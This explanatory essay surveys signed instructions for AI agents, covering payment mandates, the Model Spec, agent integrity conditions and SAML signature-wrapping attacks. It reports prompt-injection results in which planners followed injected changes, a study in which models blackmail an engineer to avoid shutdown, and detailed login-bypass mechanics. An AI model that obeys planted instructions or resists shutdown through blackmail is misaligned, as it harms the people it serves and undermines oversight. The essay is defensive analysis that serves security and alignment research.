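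The design comes with a proof that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorized action accepted, as long as the program applies the mission's rules correctly. That chance is no greater than the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same hash. The experiment used two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, in 240 attacks. The planners followed the injected change in 109 of them (45%), and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. The design nearly guarantees that result, and a program that rejected everything would have achieved it too. The 45% success rate against the planners is more informative, although much stronger models are now available.

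The proof covers symbols in a mission, which may not match the physical world. If the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the program will approve the wrong delivery. A shopping mandate has a similar weakness, because a matching product code does not guarantee that the right shoes are in the box.

*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, proposes applying the approach to agents in general, without tying it to payments or any particular AI software. It describes a signed container with three mandatory blocks, which state what an agent may do, within what limits and for how long.

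### Signatures with a formal logic

The idea is older than language models. In *Semantic Digital Signatures*, Bourges-Waldegg, Hörtnagl and Riordan (2008) observe that two people can sign the same document and mean different things. An author may vouch for the content, while a copy editor vouches only for the spelling and the existence of the sources. An ordinary signature does not record the difference, so each application relies on its own conventions, which the paper describes as ad hoc and poorly specified.

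One proposal is for signers to add explicit statements in RDF, a web standard that expresses facts as a subject, a predicate and an object. The signer also names the vocabularies that define the predicates and includes a hash of each vocabulary, so that any later change to the definitions can be detected. Checking such a signature returns either "invalid" or a list of statements that the signer made. A program called a reasoner can then work out what follows logically from those statements.

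This language can express far more than AP2's constraints, but it brings new problems. Bourges-Waldegg and colleagues give the example "Bob does not know that Alice signed the message M". Its natural translation into RDF contains "Alice signed the message M" as a part, and a poorly written program could treat that part as something the signer asserted. They call this semantic injection. To prevent it, they have the verifier mark real assertions with a secret label that an attacker cannot guess, and reject vocabularies it doesn't recognize.

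They leave open the more basic question of whether someone who signs "A" and "A implies B" has also signed B. If she names a reasoner in the signature, it is also unclear whether she has agreed to everything that can be derived with it. A signer cannot foresee all the consequences of a large set of statements, and in a sufficiently rich logic no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows. AP2 largely avoids the problem because its verifiers don't draw inferences. They test the purchase directly against every constraint, and it has to pass them all.

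The more a language can express, the harder its rules are for people and programs to check. A list of product codes is trivial to check but leaves out a pair of shoes that comes onto the market next week. A rule such as "color is red and size is 9" would include the new pair, but only if merchants agree on whether crimson counts as red. The word "cool" covers any shoe the shopper might like, but no verifier can apply it.

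### Do rules lose too much?

One objection is that the nuances of a request often matter most to the person making it. A shopper who gets ugly shoes in the right size for $149 will still be unhappy, even if the mandate is valid. *Executive Summary* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price fit easily into fields, but "close" fits only if somebody lists acceptable seats in advance.

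Supporters can reply that the rules only have to express the limits the user would mind the agent breaking. Within those limits, the model can use everything else she said, including that the shoes should be cool. If it picks shoes she dislikes, she has lost at most $150 at a shop she approved. This argument works well for money, but it is weaker when the safeguard itself depends on nuance, as in an instruction to reply to customers without promising anything the company can't deliver.

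Sometimes a person can supply the judgment that code cannot. Like the shoe request, the shop manager's instruction to refund up to $100 for damaged items combines a limit that code can check with a word, "damaged", that it can't. The shop could have a warehouse clerk inspect each returned item and sign a yes-or-no field, and code could check the clerk's signature before paying. Somebody would still have to interpret "damaged", but it would be a known employee looking at the kettle instead of a model reading a customer's complaint. However, the customer would have to send the kettle back and wait.

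### Who writes the rules?

Somebody has to define the constraint types, and definitions can contain mistakes. AP2's definition of an amount range requires a whole number of cents, but the example below it has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copies the example would expect it to mean $100.50. A verifier that follows the definition would either reject the number or read it as about one dollar. (The complete sample mandate further down the same page correctly uses 20,000 for a limit of $200.) Until everyone reads the definition the same way, the set of permitted purchases is not really fixed.

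Such a mistake is at least public, and one correction to the standard can fix it for every verifier. A model's misreading of an English sentence may affect only one version of one model in certain contexts, and developers have to find each case by testing.

Standards also take time and reflect the interests of the companies that write them. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that the donation helps Google stay deeply embedded in this market. A company that needs a new constraint sooner can define its own, but a merchant's verifier will reject it until the merchant adds support. The designers chose this because ignoring an unknown constraint would mean ignoring a limit the user had signed.

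### Who reads the request?

Filling in the fields is harder than defining them. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandates "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", but the details of that step are outside the specification's scope. This step, called extraction, turns a person's request into the text or constraints that she then signs. A language model usually does it, with all the weaknesses that the constraints are supposed to guard against. If the model writes down the wrong size, the signature protects that error. *AuthGuard-R* has the same limitation, because the program will enforce a wrong destination if an operator confirms it.

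Both designs require the person to check the result. An AP2 agent must restate its interpretation of what the user wants to buy, and she must approve this before it may act in her absence. A merchant who finds the request too vague can also require her to confirm it. In *AuthGuard-R*, a language model may propose the fields of a mission, but deterministic code checks their format and the operator must confirm them. If the request is to bring "the package" to "the office", the system must ask which package and which office before anyone signs.

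The best reply to the objection is that every system needs a person or program to interpret the request. An agent that works from a signed English sentence interprets it again at every step, often while reading text from strangers. With signed constraints, the agent can interpret the request once, before it starts browsing, and the result is short enough for a person to read. Experiments on AP2 and on signed requirement lists have begun to test how well this works.

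The trusted surface needs to show users what they are signing, a property that Bourges-Waldegg and colleagues call "what you see is what you sign". In AP2's sample open mandate, the product code for a pair of sneakers ends in "womens_9_0", but the title meant for human readers is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The verifier compares only the codes. A shopper who wears a size 7 and sees only the title could approve this mandate without noticing anything wrong. The title in the merchant's final cart does include the size, so she could catch the mistake in the direct mode, but she would have to be there when the agent buys the shoes.

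## The case for relying on the model to keep to the meaning

Supporters of signed rules leave the model to interpret the word "cool", and supporters of signed text leave it every choice the policy permits. Some people conclude that the model's reading matters most, and regard integrity as a property of the model's conduct, which developers should train and test.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

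The shop manager's ten words deal with a customer whose kettle arrived broken. They don't mention a customer whose bank has already returned the money, or one whose kettle looked fine and then gave her an electric shock. The manager could add a sentence for each case, but she can't foresee every complaint, and each sentence she adds could be unclear in a new case. If she writes "unless the customer has already had a refund", somebody will have to decide whether a $20 voucher counts as a refund.

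Employers deal with this by hiring people who understand what an instruction is for. A sensible clerk would not pay the customer whose bank has returned the money, even though the sentence calls for a refund, because the manager wants to compensate people for a loss and this customer no longer has one. The clerk would also call the manager about the electric shock. He can make these judgments because he has both the instruction and the complaint in front of him. The manager wrote the instruction in March, before she knew the facts, and whoever defines a type of constraint writes even earlier.

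The other two approaches have the same gap. Software that checked the manager's signature and the $100 limit would approve a second payment to the customer whose bank had already paid. Somebody could add a constraint to prevent this, but only after thinking of the case. Language models, by contrast, are fairly good at working out what people mean. Mowshowitz grants this in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, though he doubts that "do what I mean" will be enough in the end.

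The argument is most convincing for instructions that mainly require judgment. Someone who relies on the model to interpret "damaged" can still have code enforce the $100 limit.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published a detailed version of this approach in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version, dated October 29, 2026, argues that models must do more than interpret specific instructions and must use good judgment where those instructions don't address the situation. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for other evidence of a person's intent to outweigh an instruction.

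The Spec has a chain of command for conflicts between instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A customer chatting with the shop's model would be a user, so she could not raise the manager's limit. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

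OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience because it fails in cases the writer of an instruction did not anticipate. But in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company also rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. Its example is a user who asks for help with an angry email and might later regret sending it. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask if it needs to. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI itself.

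A model that works as OpenAI intends will therefore sometimes depart from the letter of its instructions. With the customer whose bank has already paid, it should presumably hold the refund and ask the manager. The signature is valid and the model has behaved well, yet the action differs from what the signed words call for. Now suppose that misleading text in the order record causes the model to withhold a refund it ought to pay. An auditor who has only the signed sentence and the payment records sees an instruction to refund and no refund in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know what else the model read and judge whether it had a good reason to withhold the refund.

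Asking first makes a departure visible, but a manager whose shop handles thousands of complaints a month can't answer a question about each one. The model has to judge when to ask, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases. The Spec is also written in English. The version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, which need interpretation just as the manager's sentence does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

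### Four conditions for an agent

Testing whether a model keeps to the meaning requires a definition of success. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to define it for agents under attack. They compare an agent to a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the original code, and the C compiler CompCert comes with a mathematical proof that it does. Qu and colleagues want a similar standard for the whole path from a user's request to the actions of the agent's tools, and they propose four conditions.

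| Condition | What it requires | A violation in the shop | Can software around the model enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what its description says | A label printer's add-on secretly copies addresses | Partly |
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction | The model obeys an order hidden in a complaint | Yes, at a cost in usefulness |
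| Data-flow integrity | Data goes only where its origin allows | A reply to one customer contains another's address | Yes, given a policy for each tool |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant content does not change a decision | Flattery in a complaint wins a refund | No known method guarantees it |

Tool integrity is a practical worry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public collection. Inspecting an add-on's code and restricting its access help, but a malicious add-on can still misuse whatever access it has.

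CaMeL, a system for instruction integrity, derives the agent's plan from the user's request alone, so untrusted text cannot change which tools the agent calls. This severely limits the agent when the right plan depends on what it reads. Instruction integrity does allow a user to delegate, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe, whose steps then count as authorized within that task. For data-flow integrity, software can mark sensitive data when the agent reads it and block any tool call that would send it to the wrong place. But people have to write the policies by hand, which becomes impractical with many tools.

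Judgment integrity has a formal definition. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted material that the agent must read, and J(q, d) its decision. An addition δ is task-irrelevant if it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. For every such addition, the condition requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the addition inserted. For example, if an agent reviews a scientific paper and gives it 6 out of 10, it should still give it 6 after the paper's authors add a sentence praising their own work. The praise doesn't change what they discovered.

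Software cannot achieve this by keeping the paper away from the model, because the paper is the evidence for the decision. None of the eleven defenses that Qu and colleagues examined guarantees judgment integrity. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the conditions on instructions and data flow, but it does not address judgment integrity. Relying on the model seems hard to avoid here. Developers can train models for similar kinds of invariance, such as giving the same answer however a tokenizer splits the text, but training alone does not guarantee it.

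The formula needs some repair before anyone can test it. Because sampling can change the score between two runs on the same paper, a more workable condition would compare probabilities:

P(J(q, d ⊕ δ) = y) = P(J(q, d) = y) for every possible decision y

Even then, an agent that gave every paper a 6 would satisfy it perfectly. Qu and colleagues are concerned with failures caused by attacks, but a misreading that involves no attack can meet all four conditions. If the manager meant $100 per customer and the model takes it as $100 per item, no tool has misbehaved and no stranger has influenced anything. The comparison with compilers fails here, because a proof that a C program was translated correctly relies on C's published definition of what a program should do, and the manager's sentence has no such definition.

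Deciding what is irrelevant also takes interpretation. If a customer mentions that she has shopped there for ten years, nothing in the manager's words makes that relevant, but the manager might want the model to be generous to her. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that judgment integrity is harder to formalize than the conditions on instructions and data flow, but they reply that defining it at least exposes a gap in existing defenses.

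### Does good conduct carry over to new situations?

Developers can train a model on only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude models behave in the others. In its tests, a model in a fictional setting has a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests pose an extreme version of the problem with literal instructions, because whoever set the goal would presumably not want the model to pursue it that way.

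Kutasov and colleagues began by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, but in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on examples so close to the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

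Another kind of training carried over much better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. This training reduced misbehavior on the tests just as far with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best overall in the separate audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail.

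Other researchers have found training that carries over to new settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

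In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before training them on examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the principles in the earlier documents. So examples, much like instructions, leave gaps that the model fills with what it has already learned.

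Experience at Anthropic has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues. Their most obvious method failed to carry over, and they tried many variants to find better ones. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized models that newer ones have since replaced, and they say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test. They also measured only serious wrongdoing, and a model that would never blackmail anyone could still misread an ordinary instruction, for example by misjudging a dented box.

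### What an outsider can check

The main objection to this view is that an outsider can't verify the model's good conduct. A bank can check the manager's signature without trusting the shop's software, but it has no similar way to check that the shop's model reads instructions sensibly. The model's developer may keep its inner workings secret and replace it with a new version next month, and one correct refund is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

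Supporters can answer that employers judge a clerk's good sense by the clerk's record, not by cryptography, and that tests can give a model a record too. To measure how well its models follow the Spec, OpenAI samples their responses to a set of prompts and has another model grade them against written criteria. To check the criteria, OpenAI compares the grades with human labels of whether sample responses comply. When they disagree, a further review checks the criteria, the grading and the human label for the mistake. The shop could run a simpler test by giving the model 1,000 old complaints and comparing its decisions with the manager's. From the number of errors, she could estimate the error rate and calculate a statistical upper bound on it.

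This is real evidence, and for a word like "damaged" it may be the best available. But it applies only to the version of the model the shop tested and to complaints like the old ones, and an attacker can write a new kind of complaint. The tester also has to recognize a good answer. In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026), a software engineer, says he often sees faults in the code models write, so he hesitates to trust models in accounting or law, where he couldn't spot the faults. The shop manager can judge refunds, but she might not notice that a polite reply to the customer with the electric shock had admitted legal liability.

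A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. Testers have often looked for bad reasoning in what models write out before answering, but Lindsey expects this method to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better at thinking this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's researchers are responding by inspecting the model's internal activity directly, but an outsider who can only send it questions and read the answers cannot do that.

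## Whether the verifier and the application read the same part of a document

Operators who sign instructions, whether as text or as rules, assume that the software acting on a message uses the same part of it that the verifier checked. This assumption can fail even for web logins, where the signed data is far simpler than an English instruction and is often just a username or email address. Researchers keep finding ways to log in as somebody else without forging a signature.

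Many organizations let their employees log in once and then use many websites. SAML, a standard from 2002, is one way to do this. A service called the identity provider checks who the employee is and issues a signed statement about her, called an assertion. Her browser carries the assertion in an XML document to each website, which checks the signature and lets her in. She could edit the document on the way, so the website's security depends on that check.

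### How an XML signature works

Each entry in the signed list of hashes, called a reference, gives the address of a piece of data, usually the ID of an element (a tagged part of the document). It also names any transforms, which are processing steps to apply before hashing, and records the digest that results. If e_i is the piece of data that entry i points to, T_i its transforms and H a hash function, then

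d_i = H(T_i(e_i))

L = the list of all addresses, transforms and digests

σ = Sign(sk, C(L))

where sk is the private key and C is canonicalization, which rewrites data into one agreed form. The verifier checks σ against L, then fetches and hashes each piece again and compares the result with d_i. Both checks must pass.

Canonicalization is necessary because XML software often changes the text of a document, for example by reordering the attributes inside a tag. Bartel and colleagues point out that even plain text has at least three common ways to end a line. Without an agreed form, harmless changes like these would break the signature.

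Transforms can also exclude parts of a document from a signature. Someone who signs a form can leave out the fields that other people still have to fill in, so that later entries don't invalidate the signature. If two people sign the same contract, each signature has to exclude the other, or adding the second would invalidate the first. In *XML Signature Requirements*, Reagle (2000) required the design to let people sign all or part of a document, and add or delete parts of a composite document without invalidating the signatures on the rest. The design also had to prevent programmers from building weak implementations by mistake.

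That last requirement was hard to reconcile with the others. W3C's *XML Signature Best Practices* (2013) concedes that the flexibility increases the number of possible attacks, and some failures don't need an attacker. If a programmer misspells a function name in a transform, the software may select nothing and report no error, so the signature is valid but protects nothing. Rejecting every empty selection isn't a general solution, because an application might sign all the prices in a document that has none yet in order to detect any added later.

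Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, raised a deeper concern while the standard was still being written. He asked what it means to sign part of a document, since "the outer surrounding context can invalidate, negate, or transform the meaning" of what is inside. Hallam-Baker (1999) quotes and answers his message. Berners-Lee could accept the idea if it meant signing the document that remains after removing everything unsigned, but not if the signer was taking responsibility for certain parts only in their context.

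Hallam-Baker replied that the problem was a reason to sign parts. He imagined an online shop that sells custom-made toy gorillas and emails each customer a greeting and an invoice. The greeting repeats a name the customer chose, and a dishonest customer could choose one containing markup that makes the shop's software treat the order as requiring no payment. Hallam-Baker's rule was that a signature should cover exactly what one application passes to another, so if the billing program receives only the invoice, the shop should sign only that.

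The standard lets people choose how much surrounding context to include when they sign part of a document. One form of canonicalization includes some declarations from the surrounding elements, so moving the signed part into a new envelope can break the signature. Another form, which SAML uses, excludes those declarations so that the part can be moved. A signed SAML assertion therefore stays valid in many places in a document, and Bartel and colleagues warn that the signature does not protect the envelope around it.

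### Signature wrapping

A website's login software has to verify the signature and then read the assertion's claims to decide whom to let in. In *On Breaking SAML* (2012), Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues reported that every system they examined used separate modules for these two jobs. The verifying module typically passed the whole document to the other module, along with a single yes-or-no result for the signature check.

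A "yes" from the verifier doesn't identify which part of the document was signed. Suppose the document contains a signed assertion about an ordinary customer and an unsigned one about an administrator. The verifier checks the signed assertion and returns "yes". If the application then reads the unsigned assertion, it logs the customer in as the administrator. This is called signature wrapping. The cryptography worked correctly in all the wrapping attacks that Somorovsky and colleagues describe, so stronger cryptography would not have prevented them.

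The attacker needs only one signed assertion, even an expired one, and he can get it by registering as an ordinary customer of the identity provider. He doesn't have to intercept anyone's traffic, so encrypting the connection doesn't stop him.

Over 18 months, Somorovsky and colleagues examined 14 SAML systems, including products from IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, and found 11 of them vulnerable to wrapping. Three systems, two of them among those 11, had a cruder fault. They either accepted unsigned assertions or never checked the assertion's signature. Only Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and the open-source SimpleSAMLphp passed every test.

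Signing the whole document is not enough to prevent the attack, since three of the vulnerable systems already did that. In XML, signing the whole document means signing its outermost element, and an attacker can place that element inside a larger document. The signature is still valid for everything it originally covered, but the application now also receives content that was never signed.

Other sensible precautions also failed. OpenSAML, a widely used library, checked that the ID of the signed element matched the ID of the assertion it would read, and rejected documents that used an ID twice. But a bug in another library let some duplicates through. When two elements had the same ID, the Java version of that library found the last one and the C++ version found the first. After receiving its first report, Salesforce accepted only messages with a single assertion. Its security team asked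 for a retest. Manual attempts failed, but a few months later an automated tool found another attack that worked.

### Two parsers and one document

A parser turns raw text into a structure, which for XML is a tree of nested elements. When two parsers build different structures from the same text, programmers call this a parser differential. The Ruby login library ruby-saml used two parsers for different steps of a single signature check. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how an outside researcher and one of GitHub's own each got the two parsers to find different signatures in the same document.

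A sound check uses one list L throughout:

Verify(pk, C(L), σ) = accept, and H(T(e)) = the digest in L

With a hostile document, ruby-saml in effect checked

Verify(pk, C(L₁), σ) = accept, and H(T(e)) = the digest in L₂

L₁ was a genuine signed list, but nobody had signed L₂. Both checks passed, but the second proved nothing because anyone can invent an assertion and compute its hash. An attacker with a single valid signature from an organization's identity provider could therefore log in as any of its users. GitHub found that GitLab, a rival service for software developers, was vulnerable.

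The maintainers released a fix, version 1.18.0, on March 12, 2025. It kept both parsers because removing one would have broken other programs that relied on the library. GitHub considers the broken link between the two checks more fundamental than the number of parsers. If ruby-saml had taken the digest from the list whose signature it verified, it would have been safe in this case even with two parsers.

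Another patched version, 1.12.4, rejected the kind of document used in an earlier attack but also kept both parsers. *The Fragile Lock*, by the security company PortSwigger, reports a new bypass of that version. The bypass worked partly because the check continued even when canonicalization failed, and the software hashed the resulting empty string as though it were the signed data. A PHP library had the same weakness, but two other XML signature tools did not. PortSwigger concludes that SAML libraries need restructuring, even if that reduces compatibility, because patches aimed at individual attacks leave the cause in place.

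Node-SAML, a library for JavaScript servers, had a flaw similar to the one in Ruby. Trojanowska-Korepta (2026), in *CVE-2025-54419*, traces it to a parser differential combined with a departure from the canonicalization standard. The flaw let an ordinary user log in as a more privileged one until version 5.1.0 fixed it.

### Flaws reported in 2026

Trail of Bits' *SAML* (2026) dates the first research on wrapping to 2005 and asks why programmers still can't get rid of it.

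The login software authentik had two such flaws within four months. OSV's *CVE-2026-25922* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records the first on February 12. OSV's *GHSA-c3m2-jqmq-pvp3* (2026) records the second on May 29, with a severity of 8.5 out of 10. According to authentik's *CVE-2026-47201*, the software could verify the signature on one assertion and take the user's identity from another, as in 2012. In August, *CVE-2026-18092* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, described a Perl library that searched the whole document for the user's name instead of only the signed part. Both projects have released fixes.

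Even SimpleSAMLphp, which had passed every test in 2012, had a related problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49283* (2026), the software could treat an unsigned message as valid because it arrived inside another message that had passed a check. OpenSAML needed a critical fix on November 30. Shibboleth (2026), the project that maintains it, said attackers could forge logins that seemed to come from any trusted identity provider. Its advisory attributes the flaw to the way Shibboleth's login software combined message processing with security features, though it doesn't call this wrapping.

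We can't estimate how common such flaws are from these reports, because advisories only cover software in which someone found a flaw. But experienced teams wrote some of that software, and the field has known about the problem for two decades.

Modules can also be built on different assumptions about which of them should perform a check. *Chai* (2026), a study in which AI agents search for misused cryptography, reports that the SAML specification doesn't assign the replay check to any one layer, and that many libraries leave it to the application. In one widely deployed identity service, the application never received the assertion and couldn't do the check, so a single captured response worked repeatedly. A website can also look up the wrong account after every signature check has succeeded, as in Drupal's *SAML Authentication* (2026), where some databases ignored the accents in email addresses.

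### Passing on only what was verified

Bartel and colleagues state the basic rule as "only what is signed is secure". They add that an application should use the data as the verifier hashed it, after all the transforms, rather than the original document. For example, if the transforms capitalize every letter, an attacker could change a capital in the original to lowercase without breaking the signature, and an application that reads the original might treat the two versions differently.

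Somorovsky and colleagues apply this rule in a design where the verifying module forwards only the parts it has hashed. An unsigned assertion never reaches the module that reads claims, so the attacker would have to forge a signature. They note that programmers rarely do this, because the remaining software may need the unsigned parts to interpret the message. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the outer elements that contain signed data and deleting all other unsigned elements and text.

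SimpleSAMLphp used a variant of this method in 2012. It copied each assertion into a separate tree, confirmed that the signature referred to that assertion, verified the signature there and read the claims only from that copy. One parser can do all of this, which prevents a parser differential. This is harder when a separate security gateway verifies the signature and the developer can't see how it parses documents.

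If the whole document has to go through, the verifying module can mark the signed parts with a random value r, which it also sends to the next module. That module ignores any assertion without the mark. If r is l bits long, Somorovsky and colleagues show that the attacker's chance of success is at most

max { chance of forging a signature, 2^−l }

An attacker has almost no chance of guessing r if it is 128 bits long. But SAML's rules don't allow the extra attribute, so either the standard would have to change or the mark would have to go in a less obvious place in the document.

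W3C similarly advises that a library should be able to return the data it verified, and that an application should check a signed element's position as well as its name. It also recommends signing the whole document unless that is impractical, which helps against some substitutions but does not stop every form of wrapping. W3C's *XML Security 2.0 Requirements and Design Considerations* (2013) proposed a simpler system of transforms, partly for security.

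### Gutmann's case for exact copies

Gutmann (2004), in *Why XML Security is Broken*, thought the whole approach was a mistake. He called XML "an inherently unstable and therefore unsignable data format" and argued that canonicalization doesn't really work. He preferred the method of PGP and S/MIME, two established standards for signed email, which he summarized as signing the input as it is. He imagined a trial in which the defendant produces 39 differently canonicalized versions of a contract to show that he never signed it.

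In one example, the security researcher Brad Hill replaced a $1.50 box of pencils in a signed purchase order with a $2,500 laptop, and the signature remained valid. If the signature had covered the order's exact bytes, the change would have invalidated it.

W3C's own advice on certificates, the signed files that connect public keys to their owners, supports Gutmann's view. Many older programs encoded certificates incorrectly, so converting one to the official form before checking it can make a valid signature fail. In practice, programs check the certificate exactly as they received it.

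Some mail programs delete spaces at the ends of lines, which breaks a signature over exact bytes if it is sent separately from its message. Gutmann proposes sending both in one package, but he offers less help to someone who needs to sign a form before other people fill it in. Signing exact bytes also doesn't guarantee that two programs will interpret those bytes alike. It does prevent an attacker from altering a signed message to exploit the difference, so the attacker would have to find or obtain one that was already ambiguous.

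Trail of Bits recommends replacing SAML with OpenID Connect, a newer login standard that uses a simpler data format and keeps signatures outside the signed data. This should remove many opportunities for wrapping, but programs can still disagree over small details. *Chai* describes a system that rejected a canceled login token in its usual spelling but still accepted an equivalent spelling of it.

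### Does the comparison hold for prompts?

In the online shop, the verifier accepts the manager's sentence about refunds, and the model then reads it together with a customer's complaint and other unsigned text. As in the login systems of 2012, one component verifies part of the input and another acts on all of it. An instruction hidden in the complaint plays the same role as the unsigned assertion about the administrator.

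The shop is in some ways worse off than those websites. A wrapping attack has to get the software to read a part it was supposed to ignore, but the model is supposed to read the complaint. Hallam-Baker's dishonest customer is a closer match, since the shop had good reason to include the name he chose. Berners-Lee's worry also applies, even without an attacker. If a document in the context presents the manager's sentence as last year's rule, the model may reasonably disregard the sentence, even though nobody has changed it.

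The remedies don't carry over so well.

| Remedy | In a login system | In a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on only verified data | Unsigned claims never reach the module that reads them | The model could not read the complaint it has to judge |
| Mark the verified data | Code ignores every unmarked claim | The model may still follow unmarked text |
| Use one parser | Both modules work from the same tree | No parser can reproduce how a model reads |
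| Sign everything | Works if the application reads only what was signed | The shop can sign the complaint, but the model still has to decide how to treat it |

The proof about marking assumes that the module reading the claims always checks for r and never acts on anything without it. If a model instead follows a planted order in unmarked text with probability p, the attacker's chance of success is at least p, however long r is. If p is one in a thousand and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 1,000 complaints has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

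In every SAML system that Somorovsky and colleagues examined, the attacker's chance of success was either negligible or 1. When an attack always succeeds, a developer can reproduce the flaw, fix it and confirm that the same document no longer works. A model can pass a test a hundred times and still fail on the next run.

XML has a published grammar that determines whether a text is well formed and how its elements nest. When two parsers build different trees, developers can usually consult the standard to find and fix the wrong one. SAML likewise defines where an assertion names its user. No similar grammar determines which sentences in a prompt have authority, so developers can't identify a mistaken reading in the same way. Peh writes the tags around signed prompt segments in XML syntax, so a gateway can parse them correctly every time, but the model doesn't run that parser.

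Peh expects developers to train future models to recognize the tags. That could make p much smaller, and a model that almost never confused trusted text with untrusted text might be good enough for $100 refunds. But recognizing the tags would still be a learned tendency. If two models disagree about whether a sentence in a complaint gives an order or describes one, the developer has no grammar that settles it. OpenAI's chain of command is the closest thing to such a grammar, but models have to interpret that too.

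The comparison works much better for signed rules. Somorovsky and colleagues warn that two modules can read the same document differently, whatever its format, and several programs read a payment mandate. If one program checks the amount in a signed mandate and another pays an amount from somewhere else in the message, the system has the same flaw they described in 2012. Here programmers can apply the remedy in full by passing the payment program only the verified fields, because it doesn't need to read the complaint.

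## Whether people, verifiers and models read the same characters

People, verifiers and models can receive the same part of a document in different forms. The shop manager signing her refund instruction sees letters on a screen, the verifier hashes bytes, and the model receives tokens. Her signature covers only the bytes, so it protects what she saw and what the model receives only if the bytes determine both.

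### What you see is what you sign

Designers of signing software noticed that the text on a screen can differ from the bytes being signed long before people gave instructions to language models. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, two of the company's leaders, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. It means that a signer can show that the text on her screen was authentic, and that she can't sign a document somebody has tampered with.

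Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, objected in 2005 that the phrase is "intrinsically wrong". Nobody sees the bits she signs. She sees one of the possible representations of those bits, which her software produces. The phrase also leaves out the recipient, whose software may produce a different one. Let F_S stand for everything the signer's computer does to display a document, and F_V for what the verifier's computer does. Lioy and colleagues propose the requirement

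F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ means that the two displays are "semantically equivalent". This has to hold for every verifier, on any computer, at any time after the signing. The displays needn't be identical. An order sent by fax is still good if the print is a little blurred, as long as the recipient can tell that it is complete and unambiguous. But the short paper doesn't explain how to establish that two displays are equivalent, and software can't settle this by comparing bytes.

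Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, had already shown that the requirement can fail. They made Word, Excel, PDF and email documents whose displayed content depended on something outside the signed file, such as the date, the reader's computer or a file on a remote server. The display could therefore change while the signed bytes stayed the same and the signature remained valid. An employee could submit an expense form that showed modest amounts to the person approving it and larger ones to the person paying. A student could hand in homework before the deadline and keep writing it afterwards.

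These tricks worked against signing programs that ignored the document's format and against a product built into Microsoft Office. One of Adobe's two signature modes resisted them well. The tests persuaded the researchers' university not to introduce a signing system with this flaw.

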